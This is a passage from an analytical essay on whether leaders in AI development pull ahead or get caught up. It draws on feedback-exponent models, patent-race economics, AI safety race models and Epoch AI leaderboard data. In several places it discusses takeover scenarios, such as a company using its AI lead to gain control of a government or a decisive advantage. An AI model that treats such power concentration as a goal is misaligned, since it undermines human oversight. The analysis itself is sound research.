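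| Share of progress from the leader's own research | Lag when progress is 10 times as fast | The same lead in years of progress at the old pace | Lag when progress is 100 times as fast | The same lead in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 months | 1.3 | 6 days | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2.0 | 15 days | 4.0 |
| 100% | 12 months | 10 | 12 months | 100 |

A reader of the review questioned the retraction, asking why it should matter that the lag in months has shrunk if power depends on how many more ideas a project has. Kokotajlo accepted that the objection might be right and that his model had been "a bit janky". He hoped someone would find data on whether the lead needed for dominance had shortened in step with the rise in the number of ideas produced each year.

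The table suggests that the reader's point is correct but not enough to make the original argument work. When nine-tenths of progress is public, the leader loses almost none of its lead in ideas, but it hardly gains any either. After a hundredfold acceleration, its lead is worth 1.6 years at the old pace, compared with the thirty years Kokotajlo set as his standard. The argument works only if the leader makes most of its progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year transition would probably have enough of an advantage, but on these figures it would also need a head start of several years.

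But public ideas may not reach everyone at once. In the diffusion model, the follower has access to everything the leader knows but takes time to absorb it, and the ratio rises steeply with the speed of growth. Another reader said that leaks and spying depend on human institutions and may not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would offset the shrinking lag.

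Christiano objected that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the income it could earn by selling access to them. Competitors that sell access can spend the income on more research, so the secretive project should fall behind unless it is already a large part of the world economy. Investors could support it for a few years, as they have supported many unprofitable technology companies. But if the rest of the economy were doubling every year, a project on a fixed budget would have an eighth of its original share of spending after three years.

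He accepted that the argument was different for countries. A major power could eventually pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and faster progress would make this happen sooner. A government can also tax a growing economy, so it could pay for a secret project without selling anything. Kokotajlo replied in his review that he had never imagined a company fighting the American government. He thought a company might use its technology to take control of the government from within, through lobbying and other forms of influence, which would require a far smaller lead in resources.

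### Does AI research clear the threshold?

If a leader's AI does much of its research, most of the leader's progress may come from its own work. The effect on the race depends on whether the feedback exponent, φ, is above 1. In the race from the table of exponents where φ is 3/2, the follower always stays a year behind. The follower is at 331 when the leader is at 400, at 4,444 when the leader reaches 10,000, and at about 28,000 when the leader reaches a million. The leader's level grows from 1.2 to 36 times the follower's.

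Cunningham and colleagues work out what determines the exponent when AI contributes to its own development. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate of further algorithmic progress in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, which φ describes, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with research. If the total elasticity from both effects is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power.

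The first effect alone does not appear to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for software that fall short of it when AI contributes nothing, including those of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 report on the subject for the research group Forethought. The dispute is therefore about how much AI adds.

To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The second is how much one more point of AI capability adds to research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The third is how many points the index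 gains for each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. Acceleration therefore requires each point to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research about 15% more productive. The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers 0.56. The gain would have had to be more than tenfold to reach the threshold.

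Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough, and changing its inputs can easily reverse the conclusion. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole development process. If research effort still only tripled, that estimate would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, which is above the threshold. But the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the product would be only 0.6 even with Ho's estimate. Research effort may also have risen faster than assumed, which would lower the product further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

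AI's contribution is probably rising, so an average over more than a year may understate its current strength. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. However, better algorithms may help only when developers also have more computing power for training. In that case, a shortage of chips would limit progress even if AI produced excellent ideas.

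An exponent above 1 could also be temporary. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the remaining parts eventually limit overall progress. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its efficiency. If progress in the race with an exponent of 3/2 stopped at 10,000, the ratio would peak at 2.25, and the follower would reach the same ceiling a year after the leader. A temporary acceleration can therefore create a large advantage that lasts no longer than the original lag, although a year might be long enough for the leader to use it.

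### Feedback against copying

These calculations treat the developers as isolated, and the diffusion model treats the follower as unable to do research. Combining the two gives a condition for a lead to grow. Let *E* be the total elasticity, and let *g* be the growth rate that both developers' own research gives them when they are nearly level. If the leader is 1% ahead, its research makes it grow faster than the follower by (*E* − 1) × *g* × 1%. Copying adds δ × 1% to the follower's growth. The lead, measured as a percentage, therefore changes at the rate

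(E − 1) × g − δ

If *E* is 1 or less, even a little copying makes the lead shrink. If *E* is above 1, the lead grows only when progress is fast enough. With a diffusion rate of 1.2 a year, capability has to grow at least 120-fold a year when *E* is 1.25, 11-fold when *E* is 1.5, and 3.3-fold when *E* is 2. Competitors may therefore stay close for years while progress accelerates and then separate quickly, without any change in how they compete. This could happen even if followers have always caught up before.

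The same condition applies to the scenario in *AI 2027*. When AI has sped up research a hundredfold, a six-month lag equals fifty years of research at the earlier pace. But the gap gets that large only if the lag stays at six months while research speeds up. If nine-tenths of the leader's progress came from public ideas that reached everyone at once, a six-month lag would have shrunk to about three days.

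A follower may also be able to use the leader's AI for its own research, since laboratories sell access to their models. Suppose six months of AI progress doubles the speed of research, and the follower is a year behind. With its own models, the follower works at a quarter of the leader's speed. If the leader releases each model three months after starting to use it internally, the follower can work at 71% of the leader's speed by using the leader's models.

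If both developers used equally good AI, the feedback would act like Kokotajlo's wind. If φ is 0.5 and the help from AI adds 1, the total elasticity is 1.5. When each developer uses only its own AI, the leader's percentage advantage grows. When they share the best AI, both accelerate just as much, but the difference between them depends only on φ. Because φ is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks even without other copying. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use or refusing to sell them for AI research, but it would give up the income that Christiano thought it would need.

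Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion for groups of laboratories. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, as the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the extra difficulty of the next improvement. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. More money or computing power speeds up progress without changing the number, so a leader can move fast without its number being above 1.

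Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories produces a further improvement 0.7 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could keep accelerating alone. But an improvement that both have produces a further one 1.2 times as large at each, so both accelerate. A difference between them produces a further difference only 0.2 times as large (0.7 − 0.5), so it fades. If the figures are instead 1.1 and 0.05, the multiplier is 1.15 for a shared improvement and 1.05 for a difference, so both laboratories accelerate and the gap between them widens.

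Burtsev simulates both situations with illustrative parameters. When laboratories share little, they gradually drift apart, and the first takes 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In an open group with 20% less research effort, sharing keeps the laboratories close together in the model but shortens this period to 2.8 years, which leaves everyone less time to prepare for superintelligence.

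He also finds a limit on how quickly feedback can work, because an improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it can speed up the next one. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effect of an improvement can't double in less than about ten months, however many researchers or chips the laboratory has. A leader that shortened its cycle to three months would halve that minimum.

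### When the economy feeds back into the race

RAND's model of competing blocs adds a slower form of feedback, in which a bloc reinvests its earnings from deploying AI in hardware and further research. The blocs return to balance if followers gain enough from the leader to offset this feedback. Otherwise, the leader pulls away.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for acceleration when more capable AI also brings in money for computing power and data. The sum of these economic effects and AI's effect on research has to exceed 1. If the effect on research is 0.56, as in their rough calculation, the economic effects would have to add more than 0.44, but nobody has good estimates of them. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors provide most of their money, so for now their budgets depend more on what people expect AI to earn than on what it earns.

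A lead in AI research also might not become a lead in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, perhaps because AI can check its own work more easily in programming than in most other jobs. Even so, they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

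Economic feedback works slowly, so a follower has more time to copy. If each bloc's economy grew by 30% a year and *E* were 2, feedback would widen a small lead at a rate of 0.26 a year, and a follower that closed more than about 2% of the gap each month would catch up. The earlier examples used a much higher rate, 10% a month, but they described knowledge, which spreads much more easily than the physical capital in RAND's model. A bloc may be able to copy an algorithm within weeks, but it needs years to build its own chip factories and power stations.

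## What happens when competitors choose how hard to work?

The catch-up models assume that a follower who can advance more cheaply than the leader will do so. But a follower might decide the race is no longer worth the money, and a leader might ease off once it is safely ahead. Economists have studied these choices since around 1980, mostly in models of patent races. In these models, a firm weighs the cost of working faster against how much its next breakthrough would raise the value of its position. That increase depends on where the competitor stands, so effort can change during a race even if skill and research difficulty do not.

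### A race of two steps

In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied the shortest race in which one firm can be ahead. Two firms compete for a single prize, which goes to the first to complete two equally hard steps. Each firm makes breakthroughs at random times but chooses its average rate, and it sees at once when the other completes a step.

Suppose the prize is worth $90 million, a firm that aims for *p* breakthroughs a year spends $30*p*² million a year, and interest is negligible. Working twice as fast then costs four times as much. The way to solve such a race is to start at the end, where both firms need one more step. A firm working at rate *p* against a competitor at rate *q* wins with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), and the race lasts 1/(*p* + *q*) years on average. In millions of dollars, its position is worth

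V = (90p − 30p²) / (p + q)

The firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed, 60*p*, equals the gain from a breakthrough, 90 − *V*. Since the firms are identical, *q* equals *p* and *V* is 45 − 15*p*. That gives 60*p* = 45 + 15*p*, so each firm works at a rate of one breakthrough a year and its position is worth $30 million.

Now suppose one firm is a step ahead. The leader is working for the full prize, but the follower is working only to draw level, which is worth $30 million. Let *x* and *y* be their speeds, and *L* and *F* the values of their positions:

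L = (90x + 30y − 30x²) / (x + y), with 60x = 90 − L

F = (30y − 30y²) / (x + y), with 60y = 30 − F

These four equations give both speeds and both values. The same method then gives the speeds at the start, when each firm is working to become the leader and avoid becoming the follower.

| Position | Value of the position | Gain from the next breakthrough | Breakthroughs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
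| Level, two steps to go | $23.6 million | $32.3 million | 0.54 |
| One step ahead | $55.9 million | $34.1 million | 0.57 |
| One step behind | $7.4 million | $22.6 million | 0.38 |
| Level, one step to go | $30.0 million | $60.0 million | 1.00 |

A firm that falls behind slows by 30%, not because its research has become harder but because its next breakthrough would only give it an even chance in a final contest that takes a lot of effort. Economists call this slowdown the discouragement effect. If both firms always worked at the same speed, the leader would have a 75% chance of winning. The discouragement effect raises that to 80%.

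Grossman and Shapiro prove that in their race the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. In their simulations, across a wide range of prizes, costs and interest rates, no firm ever worked harder after falling behind. However, they constructed a special case in which a firm that falls behind works harder in response to the leader speeding up.

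Lower copying costs can offset the follower's discouragement. If the follower could repeat the leader's first step at half the cost for any given speed, both firms would work at a rate of two-thirds of a breakthrough a year. On an equal budget, halving the cost would make the follower 1.4 times as fast, but discouragement cancels that advantage in this race. If effort were fixed, the same advantage would hold the average gap to about three steps.

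The leader could also sell its first result to the follower. The two firms would then be tied with one step left, and their positions would be worth a combined $60 million, compared with $63.3 million without the sale, so no price would suit both. Christiano argued that a secretive project gives up the income from selling access to its discoveries, but here the leader is right to refuse, because a sale would begin the most expensive part of the race.

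### When a small lead ends the race

Keeping a laboratory open costs money even if it works slowly. Suppose each active firm in the two-step race also has running costs of $6 million a year. Catching up would then be worth $26.2 million to the follower, but a step costs $26.8 million on average even at the most economical speed. The follower therefore quits as soon as it falls behind, and the leader, now without a rival, slows from 0.79 breakthroughs a year to 0.45. The follower would have stayed if running costs had been $5.5 million a year.

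Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that an even smaller lead can make a rival quit. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and the prize is large enough to justify one firm racing to the end, but not two. If one firm starts a day earlier, the other quits immediately, although it would have had almost the same chance of winning.

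Both firms gain experience at the same pace, so the one that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on it will never leave. The follower, which has not reached that point, would lose money by staying and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the follower has no reason to start.

The follower stays in the race only if it can hope to become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. A small chance of winning from behind is not enough. Leapfrogging is possible if the race has an early stage that the less experienced firm might complete first by luck, or if firms learn about each other's work only after a delay, so that the follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

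Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the leader needs one more unit of progress, while the follower needs two. In each period, a firm can make one unit of progress at a cost of 0.5 or two units at a cost of 2, without seeing what the other is doing. If the leader works at normal speed, the follower can tie by doubling its speed, which gives it an even chance of the prize. If the leader doubles its speed too, the follower wastes its money. Neither firm benefits from being predictable, so both choose at random. The leader works at normal speed 40% of the time, which makes the follower's expected gain from doubling, 0.4 × 5, equal to its cost. The follower quits 70% of the time. A follower that is two units behind always quits.

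The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower quit. In the limit, where firms see each other's work instantly, any lead is enough. Better information about competitors therefore makes a leader more secure in this model, because the leader can respond before anyone overtakes it.

This result is weaker when progress depends partly on luck. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that when progress is certain, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. They added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), whose main model is like a tug-of-war in which progress by one side sets the other back. Both sides keep competing, but the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort when the gap is small. In the step model with fixed rates, the leader's extra effort would be a bonus for leading,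 and it could make the gap grow even if neither side had any other advantage.

### Why a leader may ease off

In all of these races, neither firm loses anything by innovating. Jennifer Reinganum pointed out in 1983 that an established firm often does, because its new product would replace one it already sells. Suppose one more step wins the race, with the same prize and research costs as before and no running costs. The established firm earns $30 million a year from an existing product, which will become worthless as soon as either firm succeeds. It has less to gain from success because it would give up that income, so it works at 0.69 breakthroughs a year while the challenger works at 0.90. The challenger therefore wins 57% of the time.

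A leader may also ease off because it already knows so much that it has a good chance of success even if it spends less for a while. In the two-step race, months of unsuccessful work on a step leave a firm no closer to completing it. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), past work adds to a firm's knowledge and its chance of success. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up.

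Most companies also earn money during a race, not only at the end. In the step-by-step model by Aghion and colleagues, firms at the same level compete for the same customers and have to cut their prices. They can escape this competition by getting ahead, which gives them a strong reason to innovate. In a simplified version that Aghion published with other colleagues in 2005, the gap never exceeds one step, so a leader gains nothing from further research.

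Suppose a leader earns 2 a year and a follower earns nothing, while research at *n* innovations a year costs *n*²/2. If interest is negligible, each firm's speed when they are level is

n₀ = √(2 × (leader's profit − profit when level))

and the follower's speed when they are not is

n₁ = √(n₀² + 2 × leader's profit) − n₀

The firms leave a tie at rate 2*n*₀ and return to a tie at rate *n*₁, so they are tied for a fraction *n*₁/(*n*₁ + 2*n*₀) of the time.

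| Profit of each firm when level | Speed of each when level | Follower's speed | Share of time level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (price war) | 2.00 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 1 (no price war) | 1.41 | 1.04 | 27% |

A price war makes firms with equal technology work harder to get ahead, but it also gives a follower less reason to catch up. Tough competition for customers can therefore leave the firms further apart in technology more of the time.

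In 1993, Budd, Harris and Vickers found that the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink depending on which increases their combined payoff, even though neither firm is trying to increase it. This is the main influence on the gap, but not the only one.

Suppose each firm earns 30 when they are level, while a leader earns 80 and a follower 5. The leader would lose 50 if the follower drew level, and the follower would gain 25, so the leader has more reason to work. If each firm instead earns 50 when level, while a leader earns 70 and a follower 20, the leader would lose 20 and the follower would gain 30, so the follower has more reason to work. The leader has the stronger incentive whenever the firms' combined profit is higher with a gap than without one, as in the first case (85 against 60) but not the second (90 against 100). This is also true of the two-step race, where the firms'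 positions are worth more in total when one is ahead.

### Evidence from disk drives

In theory, either side could work harder, so economists have looked for an industry where they could observe who was ahead. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied the computer disk drive industry, where manufacturers competed to store more data in the same space. He tested whether a firm's position relative to the leader helped explain its decision to innovate, controlling for technological opportunity, limits on finance, and firms' entry and exit.

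Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both situations a firm has less reason to respond to any one competitor, so the weaker effect supports the view that strategy partly explains why followers innovated more. But copying may also have made followers' next step easier, which would produce much the same pattern without any difference in incentives.

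A later draft study of the same industry by the economist Mitsuru Igami, covering manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, gives more direct evidence about incentives. He estimated that established firms had a large cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to innovate before them. They were still slower to innovate, and he attributed at least 51% of the delay to their reluctance to take sales from their own products.

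*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, another study of disk drives, from 1977 to 1997, suggests that the stage of the technology matters. Small firms tended to sell their own innovations when a generation of products was new, but license them to others once it was mature. Leaders of mature generations usually stayed ahead. Followers may therefore have their best chance when a new generation makes the leader's existing product less useful.

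### Models written for AI

A country that loses a race for a powerful weapon or AI system may be much worse off than a company that loses a patent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies how this affects a state that is behind. In the model, two states may cut corners on safety. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state can see which level both have reached. In every period, each has the same fixed chance of reaching the next level. The states choose whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use, but not how hard to do research.

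Since effort is fixed, only luck changes the gap. Suppose the leader is one level from mastering the technology, the follower is one level behind the leader, and each has a one-in-four chance of progress per period. If neither deploys anything early, the follower catches up before the leader finishes in 43% of races.

Rather than wait for luck, a follower can gamble on deploying the AI it has. Suppose it will certainly be defeated unless it deploys now, and deploying has a 39% chance of bringing victory, an 11% chance of causing a disaster for both states, and a 50% chance of changing nothing, in which case it is still defeated. If victory counts as a loss of 0, a disaster as a loss of 1, and defeat as a loss of 0.6, deploying has an expected loss of 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.41, which is better than accepting defeat. If defeat is only 20% as bad as a disaster, deploying has an expected loss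 of 0.21, which is slightly worse than the 0.2 from accepting defeat.

A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one when the states are bitter enemies and even the follower's technology is fairly effective. A follower that catches up gains the knowledge to achieve the same power more safely. When the states are less hostile, or the follower's technology is weak, the follower holds back, and catching up raises the danger. Stafford and colleagues also find that making the most powerful version safer can increase the overall risk of disaster, because states that had held back may start to use it.

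*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to do research. Each can change its speed at any time, between 0 (a complete stop) and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* of less than 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its competitor's. Research costs nothing, so a follower has no reason to give up.

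If both companies race, they move at the same speed and the gap stays constant. In the alternative, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader chooses to wait for safety research while the follower continues at full speed and closes the gap without copying anything. Once the two are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety research.

A company that races advances faster than safety research by 1 − *g*. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety research. If its competitor will race anyway, a company gains (1 − *g*)α by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant rate. The table uses their example, in which α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half.

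| Rate of disaster from racing | What the companies can settle into | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Stays constant |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing | Depends on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Closes if the leader waits |

In the middle range, two companies that are level would both be better off pacing, but neither can make this happen alone. In one example, the leader starts level with safety research and slightly ahead of its competitor. The leader should wait if the competitor would slow down after catching up. If the competitor would race regardless, waiting would cost the leader about 1.5% of its expected profits, so it races too. Even under pacing, a leader that starts too far ahead of safety research will race, because waiting would cost it too much.

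These results assume that each company can see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see only deployed models, which appear after a fixed delay. A company that secretly moves from half speed to full speed gains two weeks' worth of full-speed progress for every month it stays undetected. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile, and pacing breaks down. Companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Quick information can make a leader in this model willing to give up its advantage, unlike in the 1983 patent-race models, where it protected that advantage.

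Information does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never restart. Two companies may both continue until disaster if they are slow to notice that the other has stopped, but if they notice quickly, each may wait for the other to stop first. The paper begins with an exchange from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

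### Which incentives do AI developers face?

If the first developer to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, the race would resemble a patent race with an enormous prize, and a follower might give up. But a country that gives up may still suffer the consequences of losing, which makes a government harder to discourage than a company that can move its money elsewhere. Suppose that, in the two-step race with running costs of $6 million, losing cost each side $30 million whether or not it had stayed in. The follower would then be $37.1 million better off drawing level than facing certain defeat. Since that is well above the $26.8 million cost of the step, it would continue.

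A company slightly behind the frontier can still find customers for each new model, so a single prize is a poor description of the present race between companies. These sales make each step worth completing even for a developer that will not complete it first. In the two-step race without running costs, if completing the first step brought each firm $30 million in sales without taking customers from the other, the follower would work exactly as hard as the leader. But if the developers' AI models were close substitutes, price competition would reduce what a follower could earn by catching up, as in Aghion's models.

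An AI leader also loses less by replacing its own product than a disk-drive manufacturer did. Customers can switch to a new model quickly, and the developer can run it on many of the same chips. Reinganum's effect would be stronger if a better model forced the developer to cut prices, or made the old model worthless before the developer had recovered the cost of training it.

Investors can keep a follower in the race when sales alone would not. If running costs in the two-step race were $10 million a year, drawing level would be worth $23.9 million but would cost at least $34.6 million on average. A follower would need backers who valued its place in the race at another $10.7 million or more. They might hope it would leapfrog the leader, expect a larger company to buy it, or not want to depend on a competitor for AI. But investors who favour whoever is ahead would make it harder for a follower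 to stay in, because it would lose funding as well as motivation when it fell behind.

AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so a follower that has stayed close for years could suddenly leave the race if investors' expectations change. A comparison of the developers still at the frontier would then leave out those that quit, so the rest can look close together even if falling behind usually drives a developer out.

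## How close have AI developers stayed to one another?

Outside groups have scored most major AI models since early 2023, and their records show how far apart the developers still in the race have been. One of the broadest records is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Zero on this scale is arbitrary, so gaps between models are meaningful in points but not as percentages.

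### Who has been in front

Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026. GPT-4 had held it for 352 days before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. No later leader held it for 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

The leading model changed 17 times in the list that Epoch AI drew up from its scores of 1 September 2026. The lead passed from one company to another in nine of those changes, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it on 9 November with a score of 174 to Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These two changes bring the number of transfers between companies to 11. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12, and a single pair of close scores could explain the difference.

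| Company in front | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
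| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 10 or fewer before OpenAI drew level |

From the end of GPT-4's long lead to 9 November 2026, OpenAI led 75% of the time, Anthropic 21% and Google 4%. The median lead lasted about eleven weeks for a company and seven for a model. The latest lead was much shorter. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

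Most of these leads were small. On the September scores, a new leader typically beat the old one by about two points, and in four of the 17 cases by less than one. Gaps of this size are smaller than the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it overtook. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

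Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In its first scores, Fable 5 was just behind GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.0 to 161.3. In the September scores, Fable 5 was ahead, at 162.5 to 161.7. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI led in the summer of 2026 therefore depends on which scores are used. Both sets of scores give 17 leaders after GPT-4, but some of the leaders differ.

Epoch adopted a new scoring method in the autumn. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. When the probability is as low as 72%, an observer can't be confident that the top-ranked model is the best one.

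### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in Epoch's scores was eight points. These figures look inconsistent, because the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes about seven months.

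Part of the explanation is that progress at the top comes in jumps. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.0. The first closed model to pass that level, Gemini 3 Pro, had done so five months earlier, so the time lag was five months. But Gemini 3 Pro passed it by only two points, and by April the leader was 7.5 points ahead of K2.6. At the trend rate, an average developer at the frontier would take six and a half months to cover that gap.

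A narrower comparison gives a similar range. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. That comparison stops around the end of 2025. The next table uses the September scores to extend it, and lists four American models that held the top score, each with the first Chinese model to reach the same level.

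| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 months |

The delays may be getting shorter, but four cases with this much error in the scores are too few to tell. No Chinese model on the list had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September, almost six months after its release.

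The lag looks shorter when measured on the day a Chinese model comes out. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a score of 157.3, American developers had passed that level only 4.4 months earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro. The day before, the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. By 1 September it was back up to 5.9 months, because no Chinese model had beaten K3 in the meantime. Estimates of four and seven months can therefore describe the same race. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of four to eight months, which covers both.

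Errors in the scores widen the range further. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and its lag at release would be 7.1 months if its true level were at the low end and 2.8 months if it were at the high end. The shortest historical lag is just as uncertain. On the September scores, DeepSeek's R1 came out five weeks after the full version of o1, the first American model to score higher than R1, but Epoch's earlier comparison gave no lag shorter than four months.

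A percentage difference between test scores can't show how long China would need to catch up with the United States. Older claims that the gap had nearly vanished relied on such percentages. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the American lead fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues from this that advantages in AI disappear within months. Measured in time, Chinese models were still behind more than a year later.

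### Has the field closed up behind the leader?

The number of developers near the top has grown. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study ratings from LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The site turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. For each date, Raman and colleagues measure how far the leader is ahead of the models in 10th, 20th and 50th place, averaged over eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

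Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. On the usual chess rating scale, a 100-point advantage means people would prefer the leader 64% of the time. If that advantage shrank by 53%, they would prefer the leader 57% of the time.

Some of this narrowing could happen without anyone catching up, because a longer list has more models near the top. Suppose a site lists 20 models with ratings spread evenly over 400 points. The 10th-ranked model is then 189 points behind the leader. If the site lists 40 models over the same 400 points, the 10th is 92 points behind, or 51% less.

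Raman and colleagues partly address this by counting developers instead of models. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, while the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. The faster growth near the top suggests that the field became more concentrated near the leader, because the two counts would have grown by about the same factor if the newcomers had been spread out like the developers already there.

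Customers also divided their use among more companies. Raman and colleagues calculate the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many developers' models. This is the number of equally popular developers that would give the same concentration of use, and it rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. However, OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use, and customers choose on price as well as capability.

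### Where test scores can mislead

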